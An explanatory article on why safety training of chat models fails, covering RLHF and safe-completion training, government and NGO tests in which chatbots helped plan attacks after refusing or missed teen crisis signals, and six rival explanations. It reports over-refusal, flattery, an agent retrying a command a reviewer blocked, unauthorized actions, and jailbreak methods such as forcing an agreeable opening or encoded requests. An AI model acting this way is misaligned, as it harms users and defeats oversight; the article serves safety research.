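# Why safety training keeps failing in deployed AI models: the competing explanations and the evidence for each

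## How a chat model is trained to behave safely

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on chat models. Safety training is the stages of this further training that teach a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests and to follow rules of conduct. Deployed models still sometimes break those rules by giving help they should withhold, refusing to answer harmless questions, flattering people in distress, or doing more than a user asked for. Researchers disagree about why, and most of the disagreement concerns particular steps in the training or parts of the product around the model.

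A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. Each token therefore affects the ones after it, so the model tends to refuse after opening with an apology and to help after opening with a cheerful yes.

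Two questions show what each stage of training changes: how to build a bomb, and which strategies work best for car thieves. A novelist, a worried car owner or a thief might ask the second question in the same words.

### Pretraining, examples and preferences

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. OpenAI's public summary of the training content for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same range. This stage produces a base model, which has not been trained to help or protect a user. It might continue the bomb question with more questions, a forum quarrel, a news report or instructions, depending on what usually followed such text in its training data.

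*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard way of turning a base model into an assistant. The OpenAI researchers started with GPT-3 and a team of about 40 contractors, and trained the model to imitate example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. In safety training, the example answer to the bomb question is a refusal. For the car-theft question, somebody has to decide what a good answer is, and the model will copy that decision.

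Writing examples is slow, and people find it easier to compare answers than to compose them. So the contractors also ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. From the rankings Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The training fits those numbers so that the gap between two scores gives the odds that a person would choose one answer over the other:

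P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A score gap of 1 between two answers corresponds to a 73 percent chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 2 corresponds to an 88 percent chance. The scores are noisy because the human judgments behind them are noisy. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data 69.6 percent of the time.

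They also inherit whatever the contractors took "better" to mean. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, even when a request might be harmful, and left the harder design choice to later work. Within weeks, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic addressed that choice in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected one set of judgments from workers who asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful answer, and another from workers who tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful answer, which the researchers treated as the worse of the pair. Under this scheme, a refusal of the bomb question scores well, and so does a refusal of the car-theft question if the workers who saw questions like it were looking for harm.

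### Reinforcement learning and its penalty

In the next stage the model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning. The quantity that the algorithm tries to make as large as possible is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π₀ the same model at the start of this stage. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score r over many prompts and the model's current answers to them. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from π₀. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over the current model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability now and its probability at the start. It is zero if nothing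 has changed. The weight β sets how much the reward must rise to justify a given amount of change.

The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on. Bai and colleagues give an example in which the model has to explain how American presidential elections work. Their reward model scored a fluent answer with subtle errors much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. Anthropic researchers had written the flawed answer, so it was unlike the model-written text in the training data, but reinforcement learning pushes a model toward any answers the reward model overrates, which raises its reward without improving it. Ouyang and colleagues applied their penalty at every token to limit this.

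β sets the strength of the penalty, which can be very weak. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 and report that the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 on the reward scale. Under the preference formula, a gap of 0.1 raises the chance that the higher-scoring of two answers is preferred from 50 percent to about 52.5 percent. They suspected that they could have dropped the penalty.

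If β is above zero and training reaches the formula's exact optimum, the probability of each answer equals its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. With β at 1, a harmful answer that scores 5 points below a refusal becomes about 150 times less likely relative to that refusal than it was before this stage, but not impossible. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, but it also reweights what the model could already write. Bai and colleagues asked of their own results whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or mostly narrows a model to a subset of its existing behavior, though they called the question "perhaps ill-defined". The formula also doesn't require the change to be spread evenly along an answer, and in practice the change is often largest in the first few tokens.

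Training against harm can also go too far. Earlier in the Anthropic project, many of the models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to harmlessness being easier to learn than helpfulness. A model can score well on harmful prompts just by recognizing and declining them, but it needs knowledge and skill to be helpful. Their data collection made the problem worse, since workers kept choosing the more harmful reply and the conversations gave the model little chance to learn how to explain a refusal well. A model trained this way would probably fail the car-theft question, although it would handle the bomb question.

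### Training on written rules

Developers have since moved part of the judgment from contractors into a specification, a written document that sets out how a model should behave. Anthropic's first version was *Constitutional AI* (2022), which started from models trained only to be helpful and used feedback from an AI system to make them harmless. The company now has a long constitution for Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior. According to Anthropic, Claude uses it to produce training material, including conversations in which the rules might matter, answers that fit them, and rankings of possible answers. Contractors did this kind of ranking in 2022.

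*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the most detailed published account of how written rules enter the training. It describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy, with its own rules. To make training examples, the researchers put the rules in front of a prompt and give it to a reasoning model, which writes out its working and then an answer. Another model with access to the rules discards the unsafe results. The researchers then remove the rules from the prompts and train the new model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to apply the rules without being given them. The examples fall into three types: a direct answer, a partial answer that stays at a safe level of generality, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

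In reinforcement learning, each answer then receives two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for compliance with the rules (s), and the reward is their product, h × s. Detailed bomb instructions earn no reward, however useful they are, because s is 0, and a bare refusal earns little because h is low. Under OpenAI's previous policy, a model refused anything that came too close to advice on wrongdoing. The newer policy allows a broad overview of commonly known methods in reply to the car-theft question, and a well-written overview can score high on both h and s. If a user states an intention to do harm, the model should decline to give even general information.

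Multiplying the scores can still favor a helpful answer with a minor violation over a safe refusal, because minor violations receive intermediate safety scores. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.5 earns 0.5, while a curt refusal with h = 0.2 and s = 1 earns only 0.2. Still, the new method seems to have helped. Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one with the older refusal training and one with the new method, and compared them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The model trained with the new method gave safer answers to requests that had both innocent and harmful uses, and was about equally safe on the rest. OpenAI ran and graded the comparison itself, but it is better evidence than a comparison between two commercial models, which could differ in more than their safety training.

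Current models get additional training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes training on a large and varied set of examples of the company's specification, the Model Spec. It also describes penalties for cheating and unauthorized actions, and practice against automated attackers. So safety training is routine at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It was already common in 2023, when *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt) described fine-tuning on human preferences and AI feedback as the typical method. It is much harder to tell from OpenAI's and Anthropic's publications how thoroughly other developers train for safety, especially those that release models for anyone to download and modify.

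### What surrounds the model

The company behind a chat product usually places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of the conversation. This is separate from the specification. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, points out that Anthropic's document is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, and that Anthropic used it in training. A company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, but it has to train the model further to change what the model learned from a specification.

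Filters (often called classifiers) check what goes in and what comes out, and can block an answer that the model would otherwise give. Tools let the model search the web, run code, send messages or make purchases, but they also expose it to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. Memory carries information from one conversation to the next. Monitoring looks for misuse or misbehavior, sometimes after the fact. OpenAI lists its layers for Astra as trained refusals, classifiers, and offline detection with disruption of threats. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the Model Spec, the company's rules for model behavior, describes the model and not the whole product, so features such as memory and monitoring lie outside it.

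These layers can greatly change a model's behavior without changing the network. OpenAI measured how often its models caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, in deliberately difficult workplace tasks. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, was 18.8 percent, and it fell to 8.0 percent when OpenAI added written instructions about when to stop and ask the user for approval. The same instructions made little difference for Astra (3.4 percent against 3.0), presumably because its training had already taught it most of this behavior.

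### What counts as a failure

A deployed model can fail in four ways. The most familiar is harmful help, such as giving instructions for building a bomb. The opposite is over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how cars get stolen. The third is flattering users or reinforcing their delusions. Each reply may look kind, but the harm builds up over a long conversation. OpenAI tests for this kind of problem with simulated users who respond to what the model says. The fourth is acting outside instructions, as when a coding agent retries a command in a slightly different form after a reviewer has blocked it.

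A model sometimes gives harmful help in response to a plain request and sometimes in response to a jailbreak, an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what its training taught it to refuse. Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attempt as replacing a forbidden prompt P with a modified prompt P′. The attempt succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers when it is under attack. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If every response other than a refusal counts as a successful attack, the attack success rates are 8.5 and 41 percent.

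Such rates are easy to misread because they depend on what counts as success and how many attempts the attacker gets. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic response, accurate or not, while OpenAI's test with attackers who adapt over several turns measures whether the response could meaningfully assist harm. The number of attempts matters even more. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

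Published failure rates also differ from the rates in ordinary use. OpenAI builds many of its tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly, so the measured rate is higher than a typical user would see. It also runs its main safety and jailbreak tests on the model without the surrounding safeguards, such as filters, so the rate includes failures that a filter would have caught.

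## What tests of deployed assistants still find

Outside testers usually use the same app or website as customers, so their results reflect the model together with its system prompt, filters and monitoring, some of which developers switch off for their own tests. An outsider who gets a harmful answer can rarely tell which part failed. But outside tests do show what still goes wrong in products people use, and any explanation of why safety training fails has to fit those results.

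### Four chatbots and two attack scenarios

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, secretly tested whether popular chatbots would help plan an attack. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to look into malicious uses of AI. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the four most used products: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. After consulting experts, investigators chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the power grid meant to damage the economy, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each. GAO labels the chatbots A, B, C and D in the published results, so readers can't tell which product gave which answers.

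All four chatbots resisted at some point but still supplied usable information. The two in the bombing scenario refused at first and later gave investigators the information they requested, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO used common techniques to get past the safeguards and withheld its prompts. Each chatbot took less than 12 hours to produce details such as methods and specific targets, and three of the four also suggested when to attack. GAO warns that the time needed to get this information could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

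Some safeguards acted too late to matter. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories after the investigators had received the information. The auditors couldn't determine whether safety measures or errors had caused the removals.

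GAO checked the material through research, site visits and expert interviews, and judged the plans largely viable, though they contained mistakes. One proposed date didn't coincide with a scheduled event, and AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions misplaced roads on a map and high walls that would have blocked the view of a target.

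GAO acknowledged limits to its findings. It assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed. It changed some of the checks for safety reasons and didn't test every instruction. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance, and gave no basis for ranking the chatbots. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans.

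### The companies' objections and OpenAI's replay

Anthropic's main objection was that GAO had no comparison group planning the same attacks with ordinary web searches, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots helped. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of its work. The objection matters for judging how dangerous the chatbots are, but less for judging their safeguards. The chatbots supplied some material they had first declined to provide, which is a safeguard failure even if an attacker could have found the same material in a library. Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings, but it didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request.

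Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. GAO used Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, told GAO that its moderation policies vary and that paid American accounts, like those the investigators used, are lower risk than free or foreign ones, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). If that means SpaceXAI moderates paying customers less, Grok's result may partly reflect a business decision as well as the model's training.

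OpenAI complained that GAO hadn't consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and their other sources. GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. OpenAI also reviewed 325 responses and gave the same requests to GPT-6 Astra, which it released after the tests. Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. OpenAI judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and said that Astra refused all three of those requests. GAO did not independently verify OpenAI's findings.

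If those three responses were among the 325, fewer than 1 percent of the responses OpenAI counted were failures, yet GAO found failures in all four chatbots. Both can be right because GAO counted whole projects, and a tester needs only a few failures to complete one. If each response failed independently 1 percent of the time, someone who sent 325 requests would have a 96 percent chance of getting at least one bad answer. Kevin Walsh, who co-wrote the GAO report, described similar results in an interview. He said that representatives of one company had sorted more than 300 of the prompts by the response they got. FedScoop doesn't name the company, which may have been OpenAI. Roughly a third of the prompts had led to benign answers, a third to refusals, and a third to replies that steered the user toward something less harmful.

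Counting individual bad answers can also miss harm that comes from combining acceptable ones. OpenAI told GAO that its models should refuse help when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be fine in another context. If a user hides that intent, each reply may comply with the policy while the replies together help an attacker.

The replay is reasonable evidence that Astra handles those particular requests better. It's weaker evidence that GAO would fail today, because a replay sends a fixed list of messages, while a human investigator who meets a new refusal will try something else. Repeating GAO's study on the current models, with investigators free to adapt, would be a much better test of that.

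### Differences between products, and between models

GAO's investigators tried to defeat the safeguards. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN on a test whose prompts included clues about the user that a chatbot could have picked up, such as racist language or terms from misogynist online groups. According to Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*, CCDH and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025, using 18 scenarios and fake user profiles, some of them of minors.

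Eight of the ten chatbots still helped the would-be attacker in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97 percent. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and only Claude consistently tried to talk the user out of violence, which it did in 76 percent of responses. These results suggest that deployed chatbots often help with harmful requests even when no one tricks them. Whether a chatbot refuses depends largely on which company made it and on whether the harm is obvious from the request itself or only from the surrounding conversation.

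Models from a single company can differ just as much. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* reports the results of a jailbreak that NBC News tried on several OpenAI models in October 2025. GPT-5 refused in all 20 tests. The jailbreak worked on GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, in 49 percent of attempts. Two models that OpenAI had released for anyone to download, oss-20b and oss-120b, gave explicit answers to 97.2 percent of 250 harmful queries. ChatGPT sometimes switched users to GPT-5-mini when they reached their usage limit, so the same person could have much weaker safeguards later in the day.

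GPT-5 passed all 20 tests, but that is too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. A model that failed 14 percent of the time would pass 20 independent tests about one time in twenty. Still, the gap between GPT-5 and the downloadable models is far too large for chance to explain. Whatever causes these failures, OpenAI had made one model much more resistant to them than others it offered at the same time.

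### Whether safeguards have become harder to defeat

The UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) published results on four widely used models in May 2024. Its researchers applied fairly simple attacks to harmful questions from HarmBench, a public set, and from a set of their own. An automated system and human experts graded the answers. All four models complied in 90 to 100 percent of cases when the researchers repeated the same attack patterns five times, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* (2024) reports. The models complied less often when asked the harmful questions without an attack.

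If one success in five attempts was enough to count, and the attempts were independent, a 90 percent result would require each attempt to work only about 37 percent of the time. That rate is still very high for what the institute considered basic attacks.

These results and GAO's don't show that safeguards went from failing almost at once in 2024 to holding out for hours in 2026. The British researchers measured the share of questions that models answered under attack. GAO gave an upper limit on the time its investigators needed to get material for a whole plan, and some chatbots may have provided it much sooner. To measure a change in the effort needed, the same experts would have to attack successive models with the same goals and record their hours. In both tests, every model or product attacked eventually gave harmful help.

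The better evidence of improvement comes from running the same tests on successive models. For example, Astra refused OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks much more often than its predecessor did. OpenAI credits new training techniques and says the improvement extends to longer interactions. This suggests that attackers now have to work harder against the company's main model. But OpenAI chose the attacks and ran the comparison, and its results can't show how Astra would fare against skilled people who had days to look for a new approach.

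### A test without an attacker

Chatbots can fail without being attacked. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 with protections for young users, including alerts that notify parents of dangerous conversations. In October the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, rated it an "unacceptable risk". Its testers had sent more than 4,000 prompts, some before the launch and some after, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). They used accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17.

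In one set of 390 mental-health prompts, three child psychiatrists judged that 201 called for a crisis response. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the version of ChatGPT teenagers used before August gave a hotline number in reply to 33 percent of those prompts, while the new teen version did so for only 23 percent. The share of replies that mentioned a specific medical or mental-health professional fell from 68 to 58 percent. The teen version missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made, a smaller failure than the hotline figures suggest, presumably because a reply can direct someone to help without giving a number. ChatGPT for Teens fell below the institute's own 95 percent standard in three of five categories of harm, according to Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?* (2026).

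Other protections worked. The chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay and wouldn't tell a tester how few calories a person could eat. When a tester described purging, it identified signs of physical danger and advised them to tell their mother and see a pediatrician. Common Sense Media praised replies like these for closely following OpenAI's rules for users under 18. The model could apply the rules but did so unreliably, and hotline referrals became less frequent in the release that was supposed to protect teenagers better. OpenAI introduced a new version of those rules along with the product, so it is hard to say whether the rules, the training or some other change caused the decline.

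The missing parental alerts may have had nothing to do with the chat model's safety training. Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. Four alerts arrived during other tests, all from accounts with longer histories. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only three hours after a parent links an account, and that a technical problem may also have delayed them. Common Sense Media said only some of its accounts were still within those three hours. OpenAI employees review flagged messages before anyone contacts a parent, so the fault could lie in the detection, the review or the account settings.

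OpenAI also argued that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. The institute answered that OpenAI had confirmed beforehand that the teen features had fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. OpenAI's argument could explain some of the missing alerts, but it doesn't obviously explain the missing hotline numbers, since the chatbot gives those in its own replies.

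The problem extends beyond OpenAI. In November 2025 Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab reported on four months of testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. All four missed warning signs of conditions such as eating disorders and psychosis, especially in conversations longer than a single exchange, according to LiFO's *Τα παιδιά δεν πρέπει να χρησιμοποιούν chatbots για ψυχική υγεία*, a Greek news article. When a tester said food caused them discomfort, Gemini's teen version offered tips on portion control.

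### The features an explanation has to fit

In the list below, "firm" means separate tests found the same thing in several companies' products. "Moderate" means the evidence is mixed or comes mainly from one organization, and "weak" means the evidence is old or indirect.

1. Chatbots often refuse a plainly harmful request at first. The evidence is moderate. All four products in GAO's study resisted, and the British researchers found less compliance without an attack, but most of the chatbots in the CCDH test helped more often than they refused.

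2. Persistent users can often get past a refusal. This is firm for skilled testers, who succeeded against every product in GAO's study and every model in the British one. How often ordinary users succeed, and how long it takes them, is unknown.

3. Failures appear at every major company, but at very different rates. This is firm. The rates also differ between models from the same company, as NBC's tests of OpenAI showed, so an explanation has to allow for large differences in resistance.

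4. Some failures need no attacker. This is firm for conversations about mental health, where testers who simply described their problems got inadequate replies from several companies' chatbots.

5. Protections around the model fail too. The evidence is moderate, because OpenAI disputes the test of its parental alerts. In GAO's study, one account suspension and some deletions came only after investigators had the information they wanted.

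6. Over-refusal exists alongside harmful help. The evidence for current products is weak. Bai and colleagues saw exaggerated caution in their experimental models in 2022, but GAO, CCDH and Common Sense Media were looking for harmful or inadequate replies, not for refusals of harmless requests.

7. Repairs reduce failures without ending them, and an update can make some failures more common. The evidence is moderate. The clearest improvements come from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and the decline in hotline referrals comes from a single outside test.

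## The rival explanations and what each predicts

Researchers have offered six main explanations for failures like these. Certain evidence would count against each one, such as the failure of a repair it predicts will work, or a pattern of failures it predicts won't occur.

Wei and colleagues proposed two of the six explanations in 2023. The first, the conflict explanation, is that a chat model learns to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and some requests bring these goals into conflict. If refusing would score badly on the first two goals, the model may help when it shouldn't. On this account, the fault is in the training objective, because even safety training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, which makes the result a compromise with earlier training. A larger model trained on the same objective would have the same problem, so Wei and colleagues suggest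 that developers may have to build human values into pretraining. OpenAI's practice of multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score is a partial fix.

Conflicts between norms also arise without an attack. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, points out that a model that puts helpfulness above honesty will flatter people, and one that puts harmlessness above helpfulness will refuse too much. In his view, current models can't weigh one norm against another, so the wording of a request determines which habit they follow. He wants models that can deliberate about such conflicts, and argues that reasoning models don't yet do this reliably.

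The second proposal from 2023, the transfer explanation, is that pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some forms of request that it never learned to refuse. The fix is to extend safety training to everything the model can handle. Otherwise, the problem should get worse as models improve, because each new ability needs its own safety training. GPT-4, for example, could follow encoded requests that the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read. Someone who writes in a rare language might run into such a gap by accident. But if a model fails just as often on plain requests like those in its safety training, poor transfer can't be the reason.

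The shallow-training explanation came a year later. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and that if an answer opens without a refusal, the model continues much as its base model would. The paper traces this to gaps in the training material. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for how it would continue one. Because this explanation doesn't depend on model size, it predicts that a bigger model trained the same way should have the same weakness. The fix is to train on answers that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal. Most of these failures require someone to steer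 the model away from its usual opening, but an unlucky choice of tokens or later training on harmless material can also change the opening.

According to the specification explanation, safety training fails because the developer's rules for the model are flawed. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, argue that these rules sometimes contradict one another, give guidance too coarse to separate good answers from poor ones, or use wording that readers interpret differently. In one of their test requests, a user preparing to address a board asks for a paragraph, without caveats, promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Following the user's instructions and serving the company's interests call for different answers. If the rules are at fault, models trained on the same rules should disagree most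 where the rules are unclear, and rewriting the rules and retraining should help. If a careful person can tell from the rules what the right answer is, and the model gives a different one, the rules aren't to blame.

An older version of this idea is about training examples rather than written rules. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the usual tests. These models may behave very differently in use, because neither the training nor the tests favored one over another.

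*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) is the main source for the inherent-vulnerability explanation. It treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, and proves that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out the bad part if that part has any weight in the mixture. Training would therefore have to remove a behavior completely, not just make it rare. Knowing that such a prompt exists doesn't tell us how hard it is to find, so the result is compatible with a model that fails daily and with one that fails once in ten years. Evidence against the explanation would have to show that the assumptions don't hold for real models, or that some training method does remove a behavior completely.

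The system explanation looks for causes outside the model, including missing context, faulty alerts, bad settings and business decisions. *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI Snake Oil, covers only part of this explanation. Its example is a fraudulent email that may look like ordinary marketing, because the harm is in the linked web page, which the model never sees. A model could refuse all such requests only by refusing to write emails. Safety training will therefore miss some misuse and block some harmless work, even in a more capable model, if the model lacks that information. Most defenses against misuse therefore belong elsewhere, such as in email scanners. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, and they set jailbreaks aside as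 potentially fixable. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to blanket statements, because some safety measures do make sense inside the model.

### The predictions

The entries on more capable models in the shallow-training, specification and system rows are inferences from each explanation's mechanism. The last column leaves out failures in the protections around the model, such as an account suspension that comes too late, because only the system explanation covers those.

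| Explanation | Where the fault lies | Repair that should work | As models grow more capable | Failures without an attacker | What it can't explain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | An objective that rewards helpfulness and safety at once | An objective that settles the trade-off | No improvement | Yes, including flattery and over-refusal | Why models trained for the same goals fail at very different rates |
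| Transfer | Safety training on too few kinds of input | Safety training on every kind of input the model can handle | Worse, unless coverage keeps up | Yes, on unfamiliar input | Help with violence when the request is in plain, familiar language |
| Shallow training | Learned changes that stop after the first few tokens | Training on answers that recover from a harmful opening | No change | Some, by chance or after harmless retraining | Poor replies to people in distress, where the right answer isn't a refusal |
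| Specification | Rules that are incomplete, vague or contradictory | Clearer rules, then retraining | Better where rules are clear, no better where they conflict | Yes | Why persistence gets past a refusal that the rules plainly require |
| Inherent vulnerability | Training that makes a behavior rare without removing it | Only complete removal of the behavior | No change | Rarely | Why some models resist attacks far better than others |
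| System | Prompts, tools, monitoring and decisions around the model | Better context, filters, monitoring and outside defenses | Little change | Yes, both missed harm and over-refusal | Why a new model refuses more attacks in tests run without outer safeguards |

### Why two explanations can hold at once

The six explanations place the cause of failure at different levels. Shallow training and poor transfer concern what the network learned, while conflict and specification concern the target the developer set for it. The inherent vulnerability explanation is that there is a limit to what this kind of training can achieve, and the system explanation covers causes outside the network. Safety engineers make a similar distinction. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) separates "upstream" safety, which concerns the model itself, from "downstream" safety, which concerns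 a system in its context of use.

Some attacks work by getting a model to open its answer agreeably. Wei and colleagues used them as evidence of conflict, because the model follows a harmless-looking instruction about how to begin, which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. Qi and colleagues used the same kind of attack as evidence of shallow training. Both can be right, since conflict explains why the model accepts the opening and shallow training explains why it doesn't recover afterwards. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) connects the two accounts by attributing the shallowness to a model's general tendency to stay consistent with the text so far. It suggests that this tendency also creates weak points later in the answer.

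Overlaps like this are common enough that *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) includes a class of mixed attacks. The paper describes the training data as regions. Conflict occurs where the helpful and harmful regions overlap, and poor transfer occurs in regions that pretraining covered but safety training didn't. The paper adds a third weakness, which occurs where the harmful region has too few examples for the model to refuse reliably.

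The right explanation may also vary from one failure to the next. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the smallest change inside a model that would have made it refuse a particular successful jailbreak. It works case by case because different attacks may act on different internal concepts, and an attack that works for violent requests may not work for requests about hacking.

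*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a case that poor transfer alone can't explain. Models that had answered fewer than 5 percent of the harmful requests in a standard test answered between 60 and 95 percent after further training on harmless reasoning tasks, such as mathematics. The requests were no less familiar than before, and the retrained models could still recognize them as harmful.

Some explanations compete directly, such as structural conflict and underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues observe that if a structural conflict in the training caused the failures, two identically trained models should have the same defects. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink would help any model trained on those images classify them. If underspecification caused the failures, a different random starting point should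 be enough to change which defects appear.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how often 150 small language models failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt. They pretrained three models on each of 25 data mixtures, using different random seeds, then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, again with different seeds. The failure rates correlated at 0.984 between copies that shared a pretraining run. A new pretraining seed lowered the correlation to 0.811, and a different data mixture lowered it only a little more, to 0.779. When two models differed in pretraining seed, the same one of 91 attack templates was the most effective on both in just 27 percent of pairs.

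So chance in pretraining has a large effect on which jailbreaks work, as underspecification predicts. But 0.811 is a high correlation, so a cause that all the models share could also have a large effect. The models had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. The result suggests that safety examples don't fully determine how a model responds to jailbreak prompts, which the transfer explanation also predicts. It isn't evidence that the written rules are at fault.

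### Two meanings of "shallow"

Much of the literature calls safety training shallow, but Millière distinguishes two meanings of the word. In the first, training leaves the unwanted abilities in place and makes them harder to reach, mainly by changing the first few tokens of an answer. In the second, training teaches responses to particular patterns of request, which don't carry over to new ones. Only the first is the shallow-training explanation, since the second is closer to poor transfer.

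A model that is shallow in the second sense might refuse the question about car thieves because it contains the word "thieves". *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) divides a prompt into its real intent and two kinds of misleading cue: sensitive words such as "exploit", and the formatting that marks a turn in a chat. Both kinds of cue correlate with refusals in the training data, and models learn such simple cues more readily than intent. This explanation predicts that the trained model will refuse harmless requests that contain the cues and answer harmful ones that lack them.

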